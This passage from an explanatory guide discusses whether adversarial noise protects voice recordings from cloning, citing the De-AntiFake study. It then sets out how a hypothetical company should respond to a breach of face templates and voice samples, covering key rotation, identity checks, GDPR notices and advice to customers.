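Another approach is to protect the recording by adding a small amount of noise, ideally barely noticeable to listeners, that makes a cloning model compute the wrong embedding for the speaker. In the two-number example from earlier, a voice might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). If the noise moves it to (0.8, −0.6), the similarity between the two is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the model produces a voice that belongs to no real person.

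In *De-AntiFake*, Fan and colleagues tested how well several such protections hold up when an attacker tries to remove them from the recording before cloning the voice. Existing methods removed a considerable part of the protection, though what remained still made the clones worse. The researchers' own method removed more, and they concluded that this kind of noise has serious limits as a defence. It may put off a casual user of cloning tools, but a podcaster shouldn't rely on it.

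Attackers also have the advantage of time. Someone who publishes a protected recording can't change the copies that other people have downloaded, so the protection has to withstand every cleaning method and cloning model that appears later. Noise added to photographs to hinder face generators has the same weakness.

Protective noise would do little for the invented company. Its transcription supplier needs clear speech, and the company would have to receive the clean recording before it could add the noise.

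### After a breach

The company first has to find out whether samples or templates leaked, and whether the intruder also got the encryption key and the list that matches customer numbers to names. The inventory makes this much quicker, but only if logs show which files the intruder copied. If the company can't tell, it should assume the intruder took everything within reach.

Leaked face templates are the easier case. If the templates were encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key, the thief can't read them, and the company should re-encrypt its own copies with a new key. If the thief also has the key, a new key protects only the company's copies, and anyone with the decrypted templates who can run the recognition model may be able to rebuild the faces. A company using PolyProtect should issue new keys and compute new templates from new selfies.

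Replacing templates doesn't help customers whose selfies leaked, because the new template describes the same face. The company has to stop accepting a face as sufficient proof of identity for these customers, and should do so within hours, before it has identified them all. It mustn't let them register a passkey by showing their face, because the thief could do that first. Customers who already have a passkey can keep using it. The others need an in-person document check or a code sent by post to an address that hasn't changed recently.

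The company should also warn its clients, the online banks and rental firms, on the same day. A bank may be using the same customers' selfies to reset passwords, and it won't know this has become risky unless somebody tells it. Relying on those faces alone will never be safe again, because a copied video doesn't expire.

Letters to customers should say exactly what the intruder took. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. These notices are often vague or incomplete, and IDScan's notice left out photographs. Customers can judge whether a stranger can now imitate their voice if the letter lists "a 30-second recording of you speaking, with your name", but not if it says only "biometric information".

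The right advice depends on which data leaked. A customer whose voice leaked should ask their bank to turn off voice login and tell close relatives to call back before sending money. Free credit monitoring, which is usually offered after a breach, may reveal a loan taken out in the customer's name but won't stop an impersonator from calling their relatives.

If the invented company had already shortened its retention periods, an intruder who copied the store on an average day would get selfie videos of about 3,300 people and encrypted templates of up to 200,000. The company should send the two groups different letters, starting with the people whose videos were copied. It should also check its backups and the review contractor's files for people who have closed their accounts, because they may not remember that it had their picture.
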